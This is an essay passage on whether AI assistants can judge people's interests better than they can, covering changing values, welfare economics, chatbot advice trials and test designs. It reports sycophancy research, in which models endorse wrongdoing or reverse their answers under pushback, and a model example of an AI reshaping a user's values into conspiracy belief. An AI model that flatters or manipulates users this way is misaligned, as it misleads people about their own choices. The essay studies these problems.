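Her points score shows how this might happen. In the earlier example, the extra money was worth 10 points to her and each lost hour of sleep took away exactly 6. Her values might instead determine only that each lost hour takes away between 4 and 7 points. If the higher-paid job meant losing two hours a night, it would then be anywhere from 2 points better to 4 points worse than the other job. Another $1,000 of salary, worth about a sixth of a point, would improve the higher-paid job but still not settle which job is better for her.

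### When earlier and later selves disagree

Ruth's values could be definite at 35 but different at 70. Philosophers including Derek Parfit and Richard Pettigrew have written about what is good for someone whose values change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts one of Parfit's examples. In its version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. By his present values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, but by the values he would have as a poet, it should leave him alone.

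The assistant might foresee Derek's change of heart when he does not, and so know something important about him. But the forecast alone wouldn't show that becoming a poet would be bad for him. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh his ambition against his later dislike.

Even if we count a person's judgments at every age, we still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Say Ruth at 35 would rate her life at 8 with a higher-paid job and 5 with another job, while at 70 she would rate them at 4 and 6. If both ages count equally, the higher-paid job has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If her judgment at 70 counts twice as much, the other job does, by about 5.7 to 5.3. We might give the older Ruth more weight because she has seen how things turned out, or the younger Ruth more weight because the decision is hers.

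A change of mind is easier to deal with when it comes from new information. If Ruth decides at 70 that the job was a mistake because it damaged her heart, she has learned something she would have wanted to know at 35. But if she thinks so only because she no longer cares about money, she hasn't discovered an error in her earlier judgment.

### When the choice changes the standard

Sometimes a choice determines which values a person ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* presents a mathematical model of this. The model gives a person several possible "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, whereas standard models give a person only one reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

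In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. The table shows the totals over four rounds, assuming doing nothing always scores zero.

| Whose values count | Show him conspiracy theories every round | Do nothing |
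|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −400 | 0 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | +400 | 0 |
| Whatever values Bob has in each round | +200 | 0 |

An AI that maximised Bob's satisfaction as he went along would turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it had at least three rounds, and it could correctly predict that he would be satisfied.

The paper calls a case "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Most people would probably side with Bob's original values, but there is no basis for that choice in the numbers. The same numbers would fit a child who hates piano lessons at first and then loves them, and there many people would trust the later values. Always relying on the original values would also be a problem if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, because the AI would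 keep him one and draw him back if he ever lost interest.

A more cautious rule would allow the AI to act only if every reward function Bob could have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This would protect him from the conspiracy theories, but in his case it would also rule out every action the AI could take.

Either job could change Ruth's values without any help from an AI. She might come to care more about money after two years on $140,000, or more about time after two years of free evenings. She would then approve of whichever job she had taken. Even if her assistant predicted both reactions correctly, they would give it no reason to recommend one job over the other.

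### Keeping only the comparisons that hold

Economists face these problems because they usually judge policies by what people choose, and people choose inconsistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking options only where a person's choices agree and leaving other pairs unranked. They separate the options from the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a list. One option ranks above another only if, under all the relevant conditions, the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

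Suppose Ruth picks the lower-paid job whenever she decides in the morning and the higher-paid one whenever she decides in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel's method would not rank those two jobs. But if she would never take a job with unusual hours for $100,000 when she could have the same job for $140,000, the method would rank the better-paid version higher.

The ranking has gaps, but it can't be circular if Ruth would choose something from every set of jobs. If job A ranked above job B, B above C, and C above A, and someone offered her all three, she would reject each one because another ranked above it, and so she would choose nothing.

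In practice, the gaps may be small. Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the method to 102 students' choices between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people who lived alone. About half the students and all the shoppers had made inconsistent choices. Even for them, the method left an average of about 1.3 options in each set. But these people had made many similar choices, while Ruth has changed jobs only four times.

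This approach gives an AI little room to know better than the person. Once the analyst accepts a choice as relevant, no alternative counts as better for the person, so the assistant could only argue that the choice shouldn't count, perhaps because Ruth had misunderstood the tax. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices but want them to state and justify their reasons. The method also can't detect a consistent mistake. If Kamala skipped dinner every evening when food was available, the method would rank skipping dinner above eating it.

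### Is there a true preference beneath the mistakes?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

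"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But correct reasoning need not settle how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. SuperReasoner may therefore find that neither option is better, and take the more prominent one without making any mistake. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference that correcting his mistakes could uncover.

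People can make their preferences consistent by thinking about them, but this doesn't show that they had consistent preferences all along. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice allowed him to hold either preference, but not both. After redescribing the gambles as lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his way of reflecting led to the only correct answer.

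This is a problem for anyone who asks a model which job a fully informed Ruth would want, because the model can name one even if she would have no preference.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for an identical energy supply. Their opponents reply that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner rational agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases corrected preferences on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how an imaginary agent would reason. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives the criticism. This is plausible, since the method ranks options by people's choices and makes no claim about what underlies those choices. Sugden (2021) maintains that most behavioural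 economists who give advice about welfare still rely on an inner rational agent.

The example of Joe shows that we can't assume there is always a true preference to recover. But it gives no reason to doubt that a customer on an expensive energy tariff would prefer to pay less.

### What an outsider could still know

If neither of Ruth's jobs is better for her, an assistant that claims to know which is better is wrong, however much data it has. But an assistant may not need a precise answer to know that she is making a mistake. The table uses the same points as before, except that the extra money adds 10 and each lost hour subtracts between 4 and 7.

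| Sleep lost per night | Higher-paid job compared with the other |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 to 6 points better |
| 2 hours | Between 4 points worse and 2 points better |
| 3 hours | 2 to 11 points worse |

Suppose Ruth expects to lose one hour of sleep but would lose three. The assistant could know that the higher-paid job is worse for her without knowing exactly how much she minds losing sleep, because the job is worse at every weight in the range. Its advice would be similarly secure if Ruth would reject the job both at 35 and at 70, regardless of how the question was worded.

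Much then depends on which weights are reasonable. If losing an hour could count for as little as 3 points, even losing three hours would not settle the comparison. The assistant can't infer the range of reasonable weights from Ruth's behaviour without making assumptions about which of her choices were mistakes. With too narrow a range, there would seem to be an answer when there isn't one.

The assistant could also know, when Ruth doesn't, that neither job is better for her. She might be certain that the higher-paid job is the right one, even though she has given different answers on different days with the same facts. If the jobs are on a par, she is mistaken, and the assistant could tell her so. She could then stop looking for a fact that would prove her right and think about which life she wants to commit to.

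The assistant would find it hard to be sure of this, because people also waver when one option is better but they haven't yet found out why. The assistant may have missed the same fact that Ruth missed. Its case would be stronger if she had already learned about the tax, the rota and the cost of her brother's care, and still wavered.

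## Are people better off when they follow an AI's advice?

Ruth's assistant can recommend a job even if it lacks the facts to tell which one is better for her. If assistants knew people's interests better than people do themselves, those who followed their advice should tend to end up better off. Researchers have started to test this by having people discuss their problems with a chatbot and asking them a few weeks later how they are.

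### What assistants know about their users

An assistant that can search eight years of someone's messages is now a realistic product. ChatGPT uses details that people have asked it to remember and, if they allow it, information from their past conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Remembered information can come from many places, so OpenAI tells users who want to remove it completely to check their archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

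These records leave out anything Ruth has only said aloud or kept to herself, such as the dread she felt in the lift. The model may also miss things that are in the records. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. Many memory systems search the stored material and pass only the few most relevant results to the language model. *QUMem* (2026), a paper on one such system, used five results in its experiments. If Ruth had mentioned night work in 40 messages, an assistant built this way might advise her after reading only five of them.

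OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT's memory is improving quickly, though it still often fails to follow users' preferences. Between 2025 and 2026, its score rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent for recalling facts and from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following preferences, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

Independent benchmarks make the task harder. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes one, PersonaMem, in which simulated users change their minds over up to 60 conversations and the model has to answer according to their latest preferences. In its successor, PersonaMem-v2, users never state their preferences, and models struggled with unusual ones.

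AI assistants also have trouble telling when a preference applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems, each with four language models, on users' preferences about how an assistant should deal with them. Systems that searched for relevant memories rarely found the applicable preference when the assistant had to make a decision. Keeping the preferences in a file worked better, but the assistants then applied them where they didn't belong. For example, Ruth might ask for two-line answers while she is busy at work, and later get a two-line answer when she asks whether to change careers. *PairPref* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can ignore a remembered preference as well as follow one.

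All of these tests measure how well an assistant fits its answers to what the user likes, so an assistant could get full marks on them and still give bad advice.

### What happened to people who took the advice

The largest trial of personal advice so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the rest to talk to it about their hobbies.

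Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who also got suggestions from GPT-4o. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed its advice.

The advice did not make participants measurably better off. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, mental health and wellbeing into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to where they had started. At follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.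 Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

This is good evidence against a large average benefit within three weeks, but rare benefits could easily have gone unnoticed. If the advice had raised one person in 20 by half a point and done nothing for the others, the average would have risen by 0.025, too little to distinguish from zero in this trial. Three weeks is also too short to learn whether somebody should have changed careers. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, with an extra filter for harmful advice, so current models may well do better.

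In half of the advice groups, GPT-4o also received the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and answers to questions about the problem. In these groups, 77.7 percent of participants followed the advice, compared with 73.6 percent in the other advice groups. Wellbeing at follow-up was also 0.05 higher in the groups where GPT-4o had this information. This is some of the most direct evidence that advice gets better when the adviser knows something about the individual, but these participants still ended up no better off than people who had chatted about their hobbies.

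The participants had typed in the personal information themselves shortly before, so GPT-4o had no facts about their lives that they didn't have. If it had any advantage, it came from combining those facts with what it had learned about people in general.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial from Google DeepMind, gives less reason to think that personal information helps. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. The first two groups rated their chatbots as much more personalised than the third group did, but after the first session they were less inclined to take their chatbots' advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations.

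Knowledge of the user can't explain all of that. On the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarise, so the chatbot with a memory had no more information about the user than the one without. It did have different instructions for personalising its answers, which may have put people off. By the end of the week the gap had narrowed, most clearly for the group with questionnaire profiles. Personalisation made no difference to people's confidence in their own abilities or their regret about what they had shared or decided. The trial's main results do not include wellbeing, so they can't confirm or contradict the small benefit in the British study. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health.

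After five days, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice if their chatbot had a memory or if it had no personal information about them. Friends can judge some of a person's traits better than the person can, and they know things she never told the chatbot. If Ruth stopped asking her friends for advice, her decisions could get worse overall, even with a slightly better chatbot.

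Neither trial gave the chatbot anything like Ruth's eight years of messages, so the results don't show how good an assistant's advice would be if it had such a record. Akbulut and colleagues say that email archives or browsing histories might have different effects from a questionnaire.

### Telling people what they want to hear

Advice can also fail to help because the adviser is too agreeable. Researchers use the word sycophancy for language models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One of their datasets consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time,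 but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

The forum's users can be wrong, and like the models, they heard only one side. But the models also responded to a set of actions that involved things like deception or breaking the law, and 47 percent of the answers that took a clear position endorsed the action. One person was considering pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

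The researchers then ran three experiments to test how this affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their life with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat the participant's actions as justified. Those participants came away about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

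In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people in the live chats also preferred the agreeable model. Participants rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They called the two models objective or fair about equally often, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

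The other version, however, was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment compares an adviser that always agrees with one that always objects, rather than with a neutral one, so some of the gap may come from people giving in to unfair criticism. Nobody checked who had been at fault in these conflicts, so we can't tell which group ended up with the more accurate view. In the other two experiments, which are clearer on this point, participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and an agreeable answer still made them feel more in the right. Telling them that the answer came from a human instead of an AI made no significant difference.

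The researchers tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and several were already old by then, so the 51 percent figure probably doesn't describe the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The experiments on people should stay relevant longer, because they concern how people react to flattery, whichever model produces it. Some remedies are simple. For example, Stanford (2026) reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

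### When users let the assistant decide

If people prefer an adviser that agrees with them, their ratings are a poor guide to the quality of its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to identify conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone thinking of quitting a job who starts to value titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they actually care about.

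Only about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had a severe potential to distort their actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about education and careers. People asked Claude what to do or say and usually accepted its answer, and Claude seldom pushed them towards anything. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and regretted it; one of the study's summaries includes the quote "It wasn't me" from such a case.

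Sharma and colleagues looked at how users rated such conversations, using a second set of more than 500,000 with a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values because of what Claude wrote.

The two groups of ratings come from different conversations, and no user was asked to rate the same advice twice, so the ratings don't show that people like being told what to do until they live with the results. The researchers also identified the second group partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. A user who followed the advice and was happy with it would have had less reason to come back and say so.

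Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and acted on them. Some had ended relationships or lost money, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. If Ruth approves of her assistant's advice a year later, the advice may have been good, or she may still hold a false belief it was based on.

Most of the conversations in the main sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The trend over time is unclear. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, yet conversations with potential for distortion became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may have occurred because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

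### Knowing the answer and giving it

An assistant might be able to work out which job is better for Ruth and still recommend the other one because she leans towards it. Suppose 100 people each have to choose between two jobs, and 60 of them lean towards the better one. From the information it has, the assistant could identify the better job for 90 of the 100, made up of 56 of the 60 who are right and 34 of the 40 who are wrong. If it always gave its own assessment, its advice would be right 90 times. If it deferred to the person in half of the disagreements, its advice would be right 75 times. If it always deferred, its advice would be right 60 times, as often as the people were without it.

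This makes the disappointing trials harder to interpret. If people who follow an assistant's advice are no better off, the model may have been unable to identify what was good for them, or its training may have rewarded it for saying something else. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, which has some of the same problems as ranking posts by engagement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (software that scores answers during training) that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts written to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest did not make such takeovers much more or less common.

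Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides some evidence of assistants telling people what they want to hear. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18 percent when people pushed back against its answers and 9 percent when they didn't. In one case, someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether their texts to another person were clingy, and it changed its answer after they objected.

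An assistant may be right to change its answer when a person's objection includes a new fact. But if Ruth said only "I really think the money is worth it" and the assistant switched its recommendation, at least one of its two answers didn't reflect the information it had about the jobs.

Training can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on the ways people had pushed back, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships roughly half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the practice scenarios caused the whole improvement. The graders were also Claude models, which may share some of the faults they were checking for.

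A less sycophantic assistant is not necessarily a better judge of people's interests. In the example of the 100 people, an assistant that contradicted everybody would never be sycophantic, but its advice would be right only 40 times. Greater honesty helps only as far as the assistant's own assessment is good, and counting how often it pushes back doesn't measure how good that assessment is.

Personal data could make either kind of assistant more effective. Ruth's messages might show how badly she coped with night work five years ago, and they also show that she has always liked to hear that a bigger salary is worth it. Akbulut and colleagues warn that a personalised model could tailor its advice to what it knows of someone's outlook. With a stranger, Ruth could guard against this by describing both jobs without saying which one she wanted, but her assistant has read about her last four job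 changes and could probably guess.

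## What test would show that a model knows better?

Ruth could ask her assistant to record its verdict on the two jobs before she mentioned either of them. A recorded verdict couldn't shift when she objected, but it could still be wrong. To find out how often such verdicts are right, researchers would need to study many people facing similar decisions and compare the model's accuracy with theirs.

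The table lists four ways to do this, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What researchers compare | What a win for the model would show |
|---|---|
| Predictions of the person's answers to questions | It knows what she will say |
| Predictions of what she will do, or what will happen to her | It knows her habits or prospects better than she does |
| Forecasts of how satisfied she will be | It foresees her satisfaction better than she does |
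| Results for people when a lottery decides whether to follow their own choice or the model's | Its choices are better for such people on average, by the measure used |

### Predicting answers and events

Predicting answers is weak evidence, because a model that predicted all of a person's answers would also repeat her mistakes about her own life.

A fairer test is to have the person and the model predict the same event. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) used a survey that had asked 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany how likely they were to find a job within six months. The jobseekers' caseworkers had also made predictions, and the researchers added a third set from a random forest trained on the records of people who had lost their jobs a year earlier.

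Just over 53 percent of the jobseekers found work in time, though 48 percent had been completely certain that they would. If any forecast above 50 percent counts as a yes, the jobseekers were right 63.0 percent of the time, the algorithm 64.7 percent and the caseworkers 59.7 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The algorithm and the jobseekers made the same prediction in roughly 70 percent of cases, so the algorithm's small lead in accuracy must come from the other 30 percent. It was right in only about 53 percent of those, which would have given a jobseeker who disagreed with it little reason to adopt its prediction.

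The jobseekers also knew things that weren't in their records. The algorithm's predictions accounted for 8.4 percent of the variation in who found work, and adding the jobseekers' forecasts raised this to 13.0 percent. A rule that predicted a job only when both the algorithm and the jobseeker did was right 66.2 percent of the time, though van den Berg and colleagues derived the rule from the same people they tested it on. A current language model with years of someone's messages might do better than this algorithm. But even a perfect forecast of who finds a job wouldn't show whether the job was good for the person who got it.

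### Meehl and the broken leg

The caseworkers' poor result fits a long record of comparisons between experts and formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing predictions by clinicians, who weigh the facts about a person in their heads, with predictions by formulas, which combine those facts by a fixed rule. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later preface, which reports that of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent favoured the clinicians. One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same facts the same weight every time.

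These experts were predicting what would happen to other people. The record is a good reason to prefer a formula to a careers adviser who has met Ruth twice, but it doesn't show that a formula would predict better than Ruth, who has evidence that isn't available to the adviser or the formula.

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a good formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to take into account, but this one fact makes its prediction worthless.

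The dread Ruth felt in the lift might be a fact of this kind, or it might mean nothing. People who are free to overrule a formula can easily do it too often. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 decisions between two options, and people overrule it in 20. If it was wrong in 15 of those 20, they raise the number of right decisions to 90. But if they overrule it at random, it was probably right in about 16 of the 20, and the number falls to about 68.

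Researchers could find out which is happening by asking people to write down their reason each time they reject the model's choice. They could then score cases where someone cited a fact the model lacked separately from cases where someone just disagreed. They could also give the model the missing fact. Meehl's formulas could not use an unexpected fact, but a language model told about the broken leg can change its prediction.

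### Predicting satisfaction

Ruth wants to know how each job would turn out for her, so forecasts of satisfaction are more relevant. Before she chose, she and her assistant could each predict how satisfied she would be in each job, on a scale from 0 to 10. A year later, researchers would ask her how satisfied she was, but she could answer only for the job she had taken.

| | Higher-paid job | Lower-paid job |
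|---|---|---|
| Ruth's forecast | 8 | 7 |
| The assistant's forecast | 6 | 6.5 |
| How satisfied she would really be | 6 | 5 |

Suppose Ruth takes the higher-paid job and rates her satisfaction a 6. The assistant had predicted a 6 and Ruth an 8, so the assistant scores better on accuracy, even though only Ruth correctly predicted which job would satisfy her more.

The women in Gilbert's speed-dating experiment also committed themselves to forecasts in advance, but nobody else made forecasts for them to compete with.

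The choice of question could also decide whether the person or the model does better. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity more accurately were also more satisfied with their residencies several months later. A test that asked only how long a feeling would last would favour the model, because people predict duration badly.

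### Giving the person the same facts

Suppose the assistant's forecast is more accurate than Ruth's because it has figures on how much people on that rota sleep. Researchers should give her those figures and ask her to forecast again. If she now does as well as the assistant, it had better information but no better judgment. If the assistant still does better, it must be using the information more effectively than she does. Researchers should also have Ruth answer any questions the assistant asks, including how her visit to the office went. The two will never have exactly the same information, because she can't put everything she knows into words.

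Ruth should see the facts without the assistant's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) explains how a recommendation can influence people apart from any information it contains. A judge may have private evidence that a defendant is safe to release, but still follow an algorithm's advice to jail him for fear of the repercussions if the defendant is released and commits a crime. Ruth might likewise take the recommended job because she would feel foolish if she ignored the advice and regretted it. Her choice would then be weak evidence of her own judgment.

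Researchers also have to keep the model's forecasts secret from participants until they have measured the results. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI predicted the choices of 201 people over five rounds, and participants got feedback after each round. The predictions influenced what people chose, even among those who had seen the AI fail five times in a row. An arbitrary prediction can therefore become accurate because people adjust to it, and anyone who looked only at the AI's score would think it understood them.

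### Letting a lottery decide

We can't see how Ruth would have fared in the job she turned down, but we can compare how groups of people fare. Each person and the model would separately choose an option, and a lottery would decide which choice the person follows. The trials of chatbot advice instead randomised what people discussed with the chatbot or what information it had about them, and left them free to ignore its advice.

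An experiment in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) came close to this design. In it, 120 Stanford students had about two hours to learn 84 German words and took a test a week later. One group chose which word to study next, and a computer chose for the others. The best program used a student's answers to estimate whether they knew each word permanently, temporarily or not at all. It then picked the word they were most likely to learn permanently if they studied it once more. Students who used this program got 79 percent right on the later test, compared with 58 percent for those who chose for themselves and 38 percent for those who studied words in random order.

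The program won because it used estimates, based on earlier learners, of how hard each word was. It made no allowance for differences between students. A version that treated all the words as equally hard scored 54 percent, slightly below the students' own choices. Atkinson didn't test how well students would have chosen if they had been given a list of the hardest words.

Measuring performance during the study session would have given the opposite result. The best program's students got the most answers wrong then, because it kept testing them on words they didn't know, and the students given random words did best. A survey of Ruth's first month in a new job could mislead us in the same way.

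Atkinson also told everyone that the goal was a high score on the later test, so nobody had to work out what was good for the students. Hardly anyone would let a researcher pick their career, though Levitt's coin toss influenced some major decisions. Starting with choices such as evening classes, exercise plans or how to spend a free weekend would be easier.

A method that works on average may still fail when it goes against someone's choice. Son, in *Metacognitive Control and the Spacing Effect*, let people choose whether to study word pairs in one block or spread the study out, then overruled a third of their choices. Spreading study out usually helps, and it did when people had chosen it. But it didn't help adults who had wanted to study in one block. Perhaps they resented being overruled, or had good reasons to study those particular words in one block.

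### Why only disagreements count

Suppose 1,000 people choose between two jobs, and a model also chooses for each of them. In 800 cases, the model picks the same job as the person. Those people will end up in the same job whether we follow their choice or the model's, so we can only learn whose judgment is better from the satisfaction of the other 200. A lottery puts 100 of these people in the job they chose and 100 in the job the model chose.

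A year later, the people who followed the model are more satisfied by an average of 0.5 on the 0 to 10 scale. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary, is 2. The standard error shows how far chance alone is likely to move the difference between the groups:

Standard error = 2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28

The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either side of 0.5, from −0.05 to 1.05. The result is inconclusive because it is compatible with no gain. Even if the model's choices were better by half a point, a study of this size would have only a 42 percent chance of producing a statistically reliable result.

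Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (its "power") and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For bell-shaped data, these correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96:

Cases per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 251

This requires 502 disagreements. If people and the model disagree a fifth of the time, researchers have to collect about 2,500 decisions. A study that randomised everyone without checking for disagreements would need about 12,500 people, because four fifths of them would get the same job either way, shrinking the average gain from 0.5 to 0.1.

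Medical researchers already use this method to compare diagnostic tests. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) recommends giving both tests to every patient and following up only those whose results conflict. In one example, this was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial.

A large cancer trial called MINDACT shows how such a test works in practice. Doctors assessed the risk of 6,693 women in two ways, one using clinical facts such as tumour size and the other using the activity of 70 genes (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021, *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*). When the two assessments agreed, doctors treated the patient accordingly. When they disagreed, doctors followed one chosen at random.

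The clinical assessment indicated a high risk for 1,497 women whose genetic test indicated a low one. After five years, the trial was too small to show whether chemotherapy helped them. After eight years, 92.0 percent of those assigned to chemotherapy were alive without distant spread of the cancer, compared with 89.4 percent of the others. Even a larger trial could not settle whether a difference of 2.6 percentage points is worth the side effects of chemotherapy, because that depends partly on the patient.

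### When people come to approve of the result

Asking people whether they are glad they took a job invites them to justify the decision. In *To Honor or Dishonor Student Choices?*, Gold, Asher and Carvalho (2025) let 130 people choose how to prepare for a statistics test, using a video, practice questions or both. A lottery then decided whether they got their choice or a different method. Afterwards, most said that doing both would have prepared them best. Yet people who did only the practice questions scored about as well and spent 66 percent less time.

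People in both groups of a lottery may talk themselves into liking their jobs. This biases the comparison only if one group does it more than the other, which could happen if people justify their own choices more than a model's, or if the model spends the year telling them how well things are going. Researchers should therefore stop the model from discussing the decision until the study ends. They should also ask about people's lives before mentioning the job, and check the answers against sleep records or sick days.

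Ruth might also try to make her later answers match her forecast. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* considers this possible but cites experiments in which people's reported feelings differed greatly from forecasts they had made only minutes earlier. So the pressure to be consistent is probably weak.

### When satisfaction is the wrong measure

Satisfaction is only one view of wellbeing, so a trial could also record people's moods at random moments, their health and whether they got what they wanted from the job. If the model's choices did better on every measure, we wouldn't need to settle which theory of wellbeing is right. If they brought more pleasure but less achievement, researchers should report both results rather than a single score that hides the conflict.

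People could also choose the measure themselves. *A comparison of approaches to incorporate patient-selected and patient-ranked outcomes* (2025) describes medical trials in which each patient names the outcome that matters most to them. They must choose before the lottery and can't change their choice later, since otherwise they might favour whatever had improved. Ruth might choose how often she sees her brother. This works less well for someone with adaptive preferences, who may ask for too little, so researchers should still measure everyone's health.

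### Who agrees to take part

People who care most about a decision are the least likely to let it be made at random. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research* warns that strong preferences can make a trial's participants unrepresentative. Some trials let people with strong preferences choose and randomise only the rest, but *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) points out that the results then apply only to people with mild preferences. A model might do well with people who hardly mind which job they take and badly with people who care a lot, like Ruth.

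Researchers could record each person's choice and the model's choice before inviting them to join the lottery, then also follow up those who refuse to see how they differ. Hooper and colleagues suggest randomising people before anyone knows whether the two tests disagree. In a trial of job advice, people would then agree to take part before they knew which job the model had picked.

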